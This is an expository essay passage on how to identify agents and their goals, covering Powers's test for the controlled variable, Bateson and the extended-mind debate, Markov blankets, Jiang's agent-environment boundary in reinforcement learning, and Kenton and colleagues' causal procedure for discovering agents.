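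Later work has learned quite a lot from such details. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* fitted control models to individuals who used a joystick to keep a cursor between two moving marks. According to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, such models can reliably distinguish one person from another, at least in simple movements. In *Force-Field Compensation in a Manual Tracking Task*, Squeri, Masia and colleagues (2010) had people follow a target round a figure of eight while a machine pushed their hands sideways. They found that people correct their errors intermittently, with or without the sideways force. A continuous loop like the one in the equations omits this intermittency, even if it predicts the handle's position well.

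### The test for the controlled variable

An experimenter does not need to measure the person's gain to work out what she is trying to do. Powers's method, the *test for the controlled variable*, uses the high correlation between disturbance and action as evidence about her goal.

1. Guess a variable that the person might be controlling. She must be able to perceive it and to affect it.
2. Work out how a disturbance would change this variable if she did nothing about it.
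3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough that she could still cancel it.
4. See what happens. If the variable changes as much as predicted, drop the guess. If it hardly changes, and her actions are what held it steady, keep the guess for now.
5. Block her view of the variable. If she was controlling it, it should start to drift.

Powers tried this with four cursors, each with its own hidden disturbance. One handle moved all four, pushing the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. The volunteer picked a cursor and held it steady. To identify it, Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the handle's movements had nothing to do with its disturbance, and compared this with how much it actually varied. The chosen cursor varied far less than expected, while the others varied about as much as expected, especially in ten-minute runs. When he covered the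 chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, she lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

Someone judging by correlation alone would have picked the wrong cursor. The handle's correlation with a cursor the person was ignoring could be as high as 0.8, because the handle was moving it, while its correlation with the cursor she was holding steady was close to zero.

Powers then asked people to hold some other feature of the display constant. Most were baffled at first, but they found they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line, while every cursor wandered up and down. He counted 16 features that a person could hold steady with this one handle, though only one at a time. The screen, the handle and the disturbances were the same in every case, so the choice of goal must have come from the person. This is stronger evidence about whose goal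 it is than the thermostat offered, because someone else sets a thermostat's dial.

### The knot and the dot

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) uses a demonstration that needs no computer. Richard Marken is a psychologist who has developed Powers's methods. Two people stand at a whiteboard with two rubber bands knotted together. Each puts a pen through one end and pulls. The demonstrator, on the right, has secretly told the volunteer, on the left, to keep the knot over a dot on the board. The demonstrator then moves his pen as he likes, and both pens leave a trail.

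People watched a 32-second video of this and tried to guess the instruction. None of the roughly one hundred visitors to a university's open days got it right. Many thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or drawing something, such as "a kangaroo boxing with another kangaroo". In an online survey, 26 of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Telling people where to look did not help much. Five of the 40 told to watch the knot were right, compared with four of the 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen.

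The test for the controlled variable gives a better answer than watching. Suppose the demonstrator moves his pen ten centimetres to the right. If the volunteer did nothing, the knot would move about five centimetres to the right, assuming the bands are equally stretchy. Instead, the volunteer moves his pen ten centimetres to the left and the knot stays put. The picture fails the same test, because the volunteer's drawing changes whenever the demonstrator takes a different path, and he does nothing to restore the kangaroos.

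"Do the opposite of the other person" is harder to rule out, because with equal bands it produces the same movements. Willett and colleagues built a computer model whose only goal was to hold the knot in place, fed it the demonstrator's movements and compared its pen's movements with the volunteer's. The correlation was 0.98. They argued that the mirroring must be a side effect, since the model had no information about the demonstrator's pen. This shows a system can mirror someone without trying to. But a model that was trying to mirror the demonstrator would probably have fitted the same video nearly as well, and Willett and colleagues could be sure of the volunteer's goal because they knew the instruction.

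An experimenter who did not know whether the volunteer was keeping the knot on the dot or mirroring the demonstrator's movements could give him a band twice as stiff as the demonstrator's. To keep the knot still, he would have to move only half as far as the demonstrator. If he were mirroring, he would still move as far as the demonstrator, and the knot would leave the dot. She could also hide the knot, which should disrupt his movements only if he was controlling it.

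### Limits of the test

The stiffer band works because it separates two variables that had always moved together. Until they are separated, the experimenter cannot tell which one the volunteer is controlling. Even the "right" answer to the demonstration is ambiguous for this reason. The dot was in the middle of the board, and Willett and colleagues accepted "keep the knot in the middle" as correct. They would have needed a movable dot to distinguish that goal from keeping the knot over the dot. Their model also fitted best when its set-point was slightly to one side of the dot, which they attributed to the angle from which the volunteer saw the board. If so, he kept the knot and the dot aligned as he saw them, although a ruler on the board would have shown a gap between them.

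A test that looks for an unusually steady cursor could also miss control when the set-point changes. In one of Powers's experiments, the volunteer moved the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm. The handle moved in the same rhythm when there was no disturbance. When there was one, the handle's movements became irregular but the cursor kept its rhythm, because she was controlling the cursor throughout. With G at 50, F at 1 and a disturbance variance of 100 in the equations, a fixed set-point makes the cursor's variance about 5,100 times smaller than it would be if the handle moved independently of the disturbance. If the set-point also varies, with the same variance as the disturbance and no relation to it, the cursor's variance is only about three times smaller, though the person is controlling the cursor just as well. In that case, the experimenter should check whether the disturbance shows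 up in the cursor's movements rather than whether the cursor keeps still.

Weak control is hard to detect. A person with a gain of 1 cancels only half of the disturbance, which could look like chance in a short, noisy run. Cancelling a disturbance also doesn't prove that anybody is controlling anything, since a stiff spring attached to the cursor would do the same. Blocking the person's view helps tell the two apart, because a spring would still cancel the disturbance.

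The test also finds only one goal at a time, while people usually have several, one inside another. The volunteer pulled on the band to hold the knot over the dot, and held it there to follow an instruction. To find out whether he cared about the instruction, the demonstrator could change it halfway through and see whether he switched to the new task.

### Is the power law of movement an illusion?

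The most heated argument about the behavioural illusion concerns how people draw curves. A hand slows down where its path bends sharply. In many kinds of drawing, its speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, so the speed halves when the radius becomes eight times smaller. Researchers have looked for the origin of this *power law* in the muscles and the nervous system. In 2017 Marken and a colleague claimed that the law was a statistical artefact and that researchers looking for its origin there had fallen for the behavioural illusion.

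They started from a formula. If V is the speed, R the radius of the curve, and D the speed multiplied by the sideways acceleration, then for any curved movement

V = (R × D)^(1/3)

Researchers who compare speed with radius leave D out. Marken and his colleague showed that this omission exactly accounts for any difference between the measured exponent and one third. They concluded that the law comes from the way people calculate speed and curvature, and reveals nothing about how anyone moves.

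Their critics replied that D itself depends on the speed, so the formula is true by definition and can't explain anything. They seem to be right. A car that takes every bend at the same speed obeys the formula, because D rises as the radius falls, but it doesn't obey the power law. The law holds only for movements in which D depends little on the radius, and why human hands move that way is a question about people. The critics also pointed out that planetary orbits don't follow the law, and that the exponent in human drawing varies with the shape of the curve and with the surroundings.

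Marken and his colleague did have good evidence for a narrower claim. They asked a person to move a cursor in ellipses with a mouse while a hidden disturbance pushed the cursor about. The cursor's path came close to the power law, with an exponent of 0.3, but the exponent for the mouse was 0.05. In this task, the law described the result the person was controlling, but her hand moved quite differently to produce it. The cursor's path was therefore a very poor guide to what her muscles were doing.

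The two sides may be closer than they seemed. In their answer to the critics, Marken and his colleague suggested that people who try to move at an even speed may really be holding D steady, or something closely related to it. This fits an older experiment in which people watched a spot of light travel along a curve and pressed keys to adjust its motion until its speed looked uniform. The motion they chose was close to the power law. If further tests confirm that people control D, the law will after all have revealed something about them, which is what they perceive as a steady speed.

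## A blind man's stick and a game-playing program: where to draw the boundary

In the tracking task, Powers drew the line between person and equipment at the volunteer's hand, so the stick and its wiring counted as equipment. If he had counted them as part of the person, the curve in the graph, which he attributed to the equipment, would have been a property of the volunteer.

### The whole circuit

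The anthropologist Gregory Bateson thought that people usually draw the boundary between agent and environment in the wrong place. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he describes a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the shape of the cut that the last stroke left. In Bateson's account, a series of differences travels round a circuit, from the tree to the man's retina, brain and muscles, then to the path of the axe and back to the tree. It takes the whole circuit to correct a stroke, so Bateson thought the usual description, "I cut down the tree", was mistaken in implying that a self inside the man had acted on an object outside him.

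Bateson argued that no part of a feedback circuit has one-sided control over the rest, because what each part does depends on what the other parts have done and, through them, on what it did itself a little earlier. The governor of a steam engine, for example, responds to the engine's speed, which its own earlier movements helped to produce. Whether the engine settles or runs out of control depends on the strength of the responses all round the circuit and on how long a change takes to travel round it, and the governor controls neither. Bateson treated self-correction by trial and error as the mark of a mental system. Since the whole circuit does the correcting, he concluded that the mind belongs to the whole circuit.

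Bateson's other example is a blind man who finds his way by tapping with a stick. Bateson called it nonsense to ask whether the man's self begins at the tip of the stick, at the handle or halfway up. The stick is a path for information, and a line across it cuts the circuit that explains how the man walks. Bateson's rule was to avoid drawing the line across a path if doing so would leave something inexplicable. To explain the man's walking, we need to include the street, the stick and the man, but we can leave out the stick when he sits down to lunch and we want to understand his eating.

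This rule is sensible for choosing what to include in an explanation, but it is a weaker guide to which part is steering. Even if no part of a circuit has one-sided control, some parts can have more control than others, as the dial and the weather showed in the heated room. If someone hands the woodcutter a saw, he will still fell the tree, but with different movements. If he decides he only wants a notch to hang a lamp on, he will cut a notch in the same tree with the same axe. Changing what he wants changes the result in a way that changing his tool does not. Giving the goal to the whole circuit is also odd because the circuit includes the tree, so it would be trying to cut down part of itself.

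Bateson came close to this point in a lecture printed in the same book. He observed that the weather never changes a thermostat's setting. A person has to change it, and he compared this to changing the system's "attitude". The woodcutter's equivalent of the setting is the goal of felling the tree, and that goal is presumably somewhere in the woodcutter.

The wider boundary is most useful for explaining how control fails. Bateson's axe appears in an essay on alcoholism, where he argued that a drinker who relies on willpower wrongly treats one part of himself as in control of the rest. He compared the drinker's panic to that of a driver who brakes on a slippery road and loses control of the car, a skid that nobody could explain by studying the driver alone.

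### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) also argue that the mind can extend beyond the skin, but on conditions that would exclude most trees. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player turns falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of her thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's work just because it happens outside her skull.

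Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. A twin of Otto whose notebook gave 51st Street would walk to 51st Street, even if the two men's brains and bodies were identical.

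"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he had accepted it. The paper leaves open whether the last feature is necessary. A guidebook that he consulted once would be a much weaker candidate. The blind man's stick meets these criteria fairly well while he is walking, because he always has it and trusts what he feels through it. The tree is a poor candidate, since the woodcutter encounters it only once.

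Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is concluding that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is coupled to that person. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. They add that if availability, use and trust were enough, a rock that someone always carried and trusted would be part of his memory.

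Adams and Aizawa focus on the nature of the process itself, so they want a "mark of the cognitive". They propose that thinking must involve content that does not come from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means what it does because people have agreed how to read such marks, but no such agreement gives the firing of brain cells its meaning. They also point out that brains and tools process information on different principles, which is why a brain can't play a DVD. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They base their claim that thinking stays inside the brain on current evidence, and they accept that it could turn out to be wrong.

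Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the pencil was perhaps meant only to embarrass. The example is a little unfair, because a thing can be part of a thinking system without itself thinking. No single nerve cell in the mathematician's head thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, yet nobody concludes that her nerve cells are not part of her mind.

Adams and Aizawa's logical point applies to every feedback loop. The system being controlled, or plant, is always coupled to its controller, so coupling alone cannot make something part of the controller. Their remedy, a criterion for what counts as thinking, is less help here because it doesn't identify what is steering. The front fork of a riderless bicycle does some of the steering but has no representational content. The blind man's stick might likewise be part of what steers him without being part of what thinks.

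### A program that learns from shrunken pictures

Otto gets to the museum wherever we draw the boundary, but in reinforcement learning the choice of boundary changes the results of calculations. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play video games from the picture on the screen. Because the picture is large, programmers commonly shrink it before passing it to a neural network. The network estimates the *value* of each action, which is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

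We can count the step that shrinks the picture as part of the agent, which then observes the full picture, or as part of the environment, which then supplies a small one. The program runs the same code either way, but the correct values can differ. If two full pictures differ only in a detail that the shrinking removes, they are two situations with two values when the shrinking is part of the agent, but one situation with one value when it is part of the environment.

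Jiang works this out with a minimal example. Situations A and B are equally likely. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and ends the game. The learner can only estimate the reward as 0.5 in both situations. Suppose that A and B look alike once the picture has been shrunk. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time. If it is part of the environment, the agent faces a single situation that gives 1 or 0 at random, and 0.5 is exactly the expected reward.

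Theorists like to guarantee how well a learner will do. A standard guarantee for one-step problems like this one is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here v is the average reward the learner's policy will earn, and v* is the average reward of the best possible policy. C depends on how thoroughly the data cover the available actions, and is 1 when there is only one action. The error from having too little data is ε, and Jiang sets it to zero. The last term, ε′, is the average squared error of the best estimate the learner can represent.

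| | Shrinking counts as agent | Shrinking counts as environment |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | A pays 1, B pays 0 | One, paying 1 or 0 at random |
| Best possible average, v* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error, ε′ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee of at least −0.5 is uninformative in a game where the reward is never below 0. The learner has only one available action, so it will average a reward of 0.5 wherever the theorist draws the boundary between agent and environment.

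Whether the learner has made a mistake also depends on where we draw the boundary. On one view it misjudges both situations, and on the other it correctly judges a game of chance. Adding a second action makes the difference larger. Suppose that pressing left in A or right in B gives a reward of 1, and the other two combinations give nothing. An agent that observed the full picture could get 1 every time, but an agent that observed only the small one could not average more than 0.5. A program that averages 0.5 is therefore playing perfectly if we count it as observing only the small picture, but doing half as well as it could if we count it as observing the full one.

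Jiang considers an extreme case in which the agent observes the computer's entire memory, including the generator that produces the game's "random" numbers. Nothing in the game would then be random. Some planning programs work this way. They save the memory, try several continuations and then restore the saved copy. Such a planner could step aside before a monster appeared at a supposedly random spot, and a learner that saw only the screen could not work out why. Jiang shows that when the learner observes less than the demonstrator, even demonstrations of optimal play can be completely useless to it.

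### What does not depend on the boundary

Jiang's remedy is to state the theorist's assumptions without referring to situations one at a time. He does not ask for an estimate that is right in A and right in B. He asks for an estimate, f\*, that is right on average:

average of f\* = average reward

This has to hold for every mix of situations and actions that the learner's own candidate policies would produce. A further condition ensures that a learner can find f\* by making its squared errors small. The guarantee then becomes

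v ≥ v(f\*) − 2√(Cε)

where v(f\*) is the average reward of a policy that always takes the action f\* rates highest. In the example, the estimate averages 0.5 and so does the reward, on both views of the shrinking. The guarantee is therefore 0.5 on both. Jiang proves a similar result for a learning method that plans over many steps.

Averages work because anyone can measure them. A programmer can find out how much a fixed policy earns by letting it play many times and averaging the scores, without saying which part of the program is the agent. To check the estimate for A alone, she would have to return to A repeatedly, and whether she had done so would depend on what counted as the same situation. Jiang proves that, in the worst case, no method given a finite record of ordinary play can tell appreciably better than guessing whether a learner can represent the right values.

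The new guarantee has a drawback. It compares the learner with the policy based on f\*, not with the best possible policy, because the best policy depends on the boundary. Jiang does not want theorists to give up the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier. He preserves a prediction of how well the program will do by making that prediction independent of the boundary, so his result gives no reason to prefer one boundary to another.

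### Two rules for placing the line

Sutton and Barto's rule, that whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, gives a reason for where to draw the boundary. A fixed shrinking step belongs to the environment because the learner cannot alter it, while the layers of the neural network belong to the agent because training alters them. If a programmer freezes the early layers halfway through training, they become part of the environment, even though freezing them doesn't change the program's next move. That is reasonable if we are mainly interested in learning.

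The rule works less well for things other than learning programs. The temperature determines how a thermostat's coil bends, so the coil can change nothing at will, and the rule leaves no agent. For the blind man, the answer depends on whether we consider what his brain controls or what the whole man controls. His brain cannot change his muscles at will, and the man cannot change the length of his stick. In each case, someone has to propose an agent before the rule can exclude parts of it.

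The *Markov blanket* looks more promising, because its definition does not mention agents. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. A set of variables, b, is a blanket between some internal variables, μ, and some external ones, η, if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Once we know the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. In a network of causes, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Supporters of the *free energy principle*, a theory of living systems associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, use blankets to mark where a living thing ends. Such a blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's blanket is its membrane.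 *Multiscale integration* describes the blanket as a "principled account of what constitutes a system, and what does not".

In a small heating system, the room is equally likely to be cold or warm. A sensor reports which, and is right nine times in ten. A switch turns the heater on if the report is "cold" and off if it is "warm", except that one time in ten it does the opposite. If we know only that the switch is on, the probability that the room was cold is 82 per cent. If we know that the sensor reported "cold", the probability is 90 per cent, whether the switch is on or off. The report therefore separates the switch from the state of the room that the sensor measured. But the heater then warms the room, so the blanket between the switch and the room must include both the report and the heater's output.

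The definition gives the answer an engineer would expect, but it also gives many others. The same two quantities separate the room from the switch, so we could just as well call the room the inside, as with the symmetry of actions and observations. Every variable in the network has a blanket, and the sensor's consists of the room's first temperature and the switch. For the blind man, whatever passes through the handle separates him from the stick, and whatever passes through the tip separates man and stick from the street. Supporters of the theory can accept this. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls the placing of a blanket "essentially relative and variable" and describes blankets within blankets almost without end. But then we cannot use the existence of a blanket to decide where the agent stops.

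Whether a system has a given blanket can also depend on whether we look at an instant or at a history. Suppose a thermostat has a sensor that reports only "below 20" or "not below 20", and a timer that records how long the heater has been on. The sensor now reports "below 20" and the heater is on. The room is probably warmer if the timer shows fifty minutes than if it shows five, so the timer carries information about the room that the present report and output don't. The present report and output are therefore not a blanket. The full history of reports and outputs would be one, because it fixes what the timer shows.

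*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of "Markov blanket". According to a summary by Baltieri (2021), one of the paper's four authors, a "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that a scientist uses as an instrument, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The danger is that people will trust claims about Friston blankets because the mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound, though that mathematics does not justify those claims. The blanket in the heating system depended on somebody's list of variables, and a different list would have had different blankets.

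*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds are the same construct in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for systems that change partly at random over time. That may be true of the definition, but the timer suggests that a blanket in one setting need not be a blanket in the other. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes the middle position that a blanket in a model can usefully approximate a boundary in the world. This is convincing for a cell, because a biologist can puncture the membrane and watch the contents mix with the surroundings. It is harder to think of an equivalent experiment for a line halfway up a stick.

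Even a real blanket might not settle the dispute about Otto. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind is confined to the head. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) counts two objects with very different insides as the same type if the statistics at their boundaries match, because they interact with their environment in the same way. The paper treats this as a useful feature, but it is also a limit, since Block's enormous table of conversations and a person who talked in the same way would be the same type of object.

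### Four conditions and a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the boundary is only one of several things an observer has to choose. They build on Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition of agency, which they present as four conditions. A system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does to pursue them. (The 2009 definition treats the last two as one.) Abel and colleagues call an observer's choices about all four a *reference frame*, and claim that without one, nobody can say whether a system is an agent.

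They cite Jiang's program and a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr to discuss where the boundary lies. Bohr said that a stick in someone's hand could count as part of the person or not, depending on how the person was using it.

A bird flapping its wings differs from a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball because the bird is the source of its action. Abel and colleagues point to a causal method for finding agents and note that its result depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. The method finds an agent with one reasonable list of variables but not with another.

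Goals are a problem because almost anything can seem to have one. A rock, for example, might have the goal of rolling downhill. The same difficulty arises mathematically in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program tries to infer the reward that would explain observed behaviour. A reward of zero for every action always fits, because it makes all actions equally good. Researchers therefore add a principle to choose among the possible rewards, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

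A policy that always gives the same action for the same input adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule for choosing actions counts. Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

### Does a frame make the answer arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues say that these choices are arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that the answer depends on them. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose a reference, the speed is settled, and a rule converts the speed measured from the track into the speed measured from a moving car. We have no such rule so far for frames for agency. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

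Some dependence on the frame is harmless. A man with a stick weighs more than the man alone, but weight is not a matter of opinion, because "the man" and "the man with his stick" are different things to weigh. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case does not rest on the boundary alone. But much the same reply applies to adapting. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, and its rule does not change with experience. Both statements are true in every frame, so two people who disagreed about whether the thermostat "adapts" would agree once they said which sense they meant.

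Goals are the hard case, but some choices of goal are still worse than others. A reward of zero fits whatever the blind man does because it rules nothing out. If we say that he is heading for the station, we expect him to find another way when the pavement is blocked, and we can be wrong. Saying that the rock wants to convince us it is a rock has the same flaw as the zero reward, since nothing the rock did would count against it. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing frames. Preferring attributions that could prove wrong but don't is still a choice, but anyone who wants to predict what the man will do has a reason to make it. This preference will not always leave only one attribution, as we saw with the torpedo and the noise-maker.

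Moving the boundary shows which claims depend on it. In Jiang's example, the program averages 0.5 wherever the boundary is drawn, but whether it misjudges situation A depends on the boundary. People who disagree about that misjudgment should first check that they have drawn the same boundary. Moving the boundary from the blind man's palm to the tip of his stick does not change where he is going, but it does change what counts as an observation, from a jolt in his hand to the kerb itself.

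The boundary may still matter for other reasons, such as deciding whether a thief who snatches the stick has taken property or injured a man. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Studying how the blind man gets to the station doesn't help decide whether they were right, because he needs the stick to get there wherever the boundary is drawn.

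## A mouse and a two-part learning program: finding the agent by experiment

Asking whether the blind man's stick is part of him assumes that he is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a procedure that starts instead with a list of variables and uses experiments to work out which are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

They start from the idea that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would get past. A firm that has found the most profitable price would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. On this definition, the firm is an agent and the rock is not. In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the experimenter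 looks for actions that cancel a disturbance, whereas here the experimenter changes what the actions lead to and checks whether the policy changes.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if we held all the other variables fixed.

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on the middle one of three squares in a row. Its decision, D, is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. Its final position is X. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U.

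If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. But a clockwork mouse that always rolls right would also succeed 70 per cent of the time, and its graph would look the same.

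To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable to represent how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the 0.75 that describes the ice, the mechanism of U is the 0.9 that describes the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing.

A mouse that learns violates an assumption researchers often make when they study causation, that mechanisms do not affect each other. The assumption holds for altitude and temperature, because air gets colder with altitude according to the same physical law however mountainous a country is. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that the 0.9 becomes 0.1. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70. If the mouse learns to go left, changing the mechanism of U has changed the mechanism of D, and the graph needs an arrow from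 the first mechanism to the second. The clockwork mouse keeps rolling right after the same change, so its graph does not need that arrow.

The mouse has to learn about the change before it can adapt. If the experimenter moves the cheese for only one trial after the mouse has formed its habit, the mouse will still go right. She has to change where the cheese *usually* is, then wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. If the mouse never changes its rule, it may not care about cheese, or it may just be slow to learn. A small change can also have no effect. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so even a perfect mouse would keep going right.

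The new arrow goes from the cheese back to the choice, opposite to the arrows in D → X → U. Kenton and colleagues connect this with the idea that agents are a way for the future to influence the past. As with the torpedo, this isn't mysterious, because the mouse learned about the cheese in earlier trials.

### Which variable does the mouse care about?

The mouse should also respond to changes in the ice. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time, it does better to choose left and slip to the right, which again gives it a 0.70 chance of the cheese. So far, the mouse might want the cheese, or it might just like being on the right-hand square in the first experiment's usual conditions.

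To test whether the mouse values the right-hand square itself or only the cheese, the experimenter could give it cheese at random, wherever it ends up, and then change the ice again. A mouse that only wanted cheese would no longer adapt to the ice. If the mouse kept adapting so as to reach the square, it would seem to value the square for its own sake.

She can also make the *choice* irrelevant by carrying the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. If the mouse still changes its rule when she moves the cheese, it cannot be doing so because of what the choice achieves. It might instead be turning towards the smell by reflex.

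Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism to another *terminal* if it passes both tests. For an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, this means:

- the rule for D still responds to the mechanism of U when U has no further effects; and
- the rule for D stops responding when D has no effects.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice to the rule isn't, because it disappears once the mouse's position no longer affects the cheese.

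### The procedure and its assumptions

In the full procedure, the experimenter first looks for every arrow in the graph. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, she changes the first, holds all the rest fixed and checks whether the second changes. She repeats this for each pair, in both directions, and for each combination of values of the remaining variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, that could take 23,040 comparisons, although Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist. She then uses the two tests above to label the terminal arrows.

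A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a goal, or *utility*, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, this gives one agent with one decision and one goal, and the position is only a means to that goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents if five assumptions hold. In plain terms, they are:

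1. Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to each other, and are not connected in this way to another agent's.
2. After every change, each agent does the best it can in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. An agent that has several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.
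5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

These conditions are hard to meet, because no mouse does the best it can in every situation and few experimenters can control everything around one. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds a decision if the experimenter includes something the agent cares about and can change it enough that a different rule would work better for the agent, and if the agent can respond to the change. But the procedure may then also label something a decision when it isn't one.

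Ashby's homeostat fits the informal definition of an agent quite well, because it searched for a new setting when Ashby reversed a connection. But the proof does not cover the homeostat, because it kept the first acceptable setting it found and so had no fixed order of preference.

### An actor and a critic

We would expect to find one agent in the mouse, since it is one animal. It is harder to tell how many agents there are in an *actor-critic* program, a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses these estimates to choose an action.

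In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the program acts once. The actor's choice, A, affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. The critic's estimates are Q, and Y is its estimate for the action that the actor chose. The actor's utility is Y, because it just wants the action with the best rating. The critic wants its estimate to match the reward, so its utility is

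W = −(R − Y)²

This is zero when the estimate is exactly right and falls as the error grows.

The actor responds to a change in the world only through the critic. Suppose that action 1 gives a reward of 2 and action 2 gives a reward of 5. The critic has learned this, so the actor chooses action 2. Now the experimenter changes the world so that action 2 gives a reward of only 1. If she prevents the critic from changing, the actor keeps choosing action 2, because the critic still rates it 5. If she lets the critic learn, the rating falls to 1 and the actor switches to action 1.

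The procedure therefore finds two agents. The actor chooses A for the sake of Y, and the critic chooses Q for the sake of W. Neither has reward as its goal, since a high rating meets the actor's goal even if the rating is wrong, and an accurate estimate meets the critic's goal even if the reward is low.

The program as a whole learns to choose actions that bring more reward, but one could easily draw it with the critic as the only agent and the actor as just another part of the system. In that graph, the critic's estimates affect its score through Y, and neither the state nor the reward lies on that path. Researchers who use these graphs to study an agent's incentives would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility of modeling the system this way as a reason to doubt conclusions based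 on such graphs.

We can leave out the critic, its estimates and both internal utilities, and keep only the action, the state and the reward. The procedure then finds a single agent that chooses its action to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this description accurate too, only less detailed. So the program is two agents with two goals or one agent with a third goal, depending on how much detail we include. The mistake was to include both parts but count only one as an agent.

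### Finished thermostats and trained programs

A finished thermostat does not adapt when someone connects it to a cooler, but its designers would have changed the design if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only *together with* the process that made it. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. During training, a change in the environment leads to a different policy. After training, the policy usually stays the same even if its actions have different consequences. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. They see this as an insight as well as an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

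This is reasonable for the thermostat but less helpful to somebody who has to deal with the finished program. A chess program will still exploit an opponent's mistakes after its training has ended, and it does the opponent little good to know that the agent includes last year's training.

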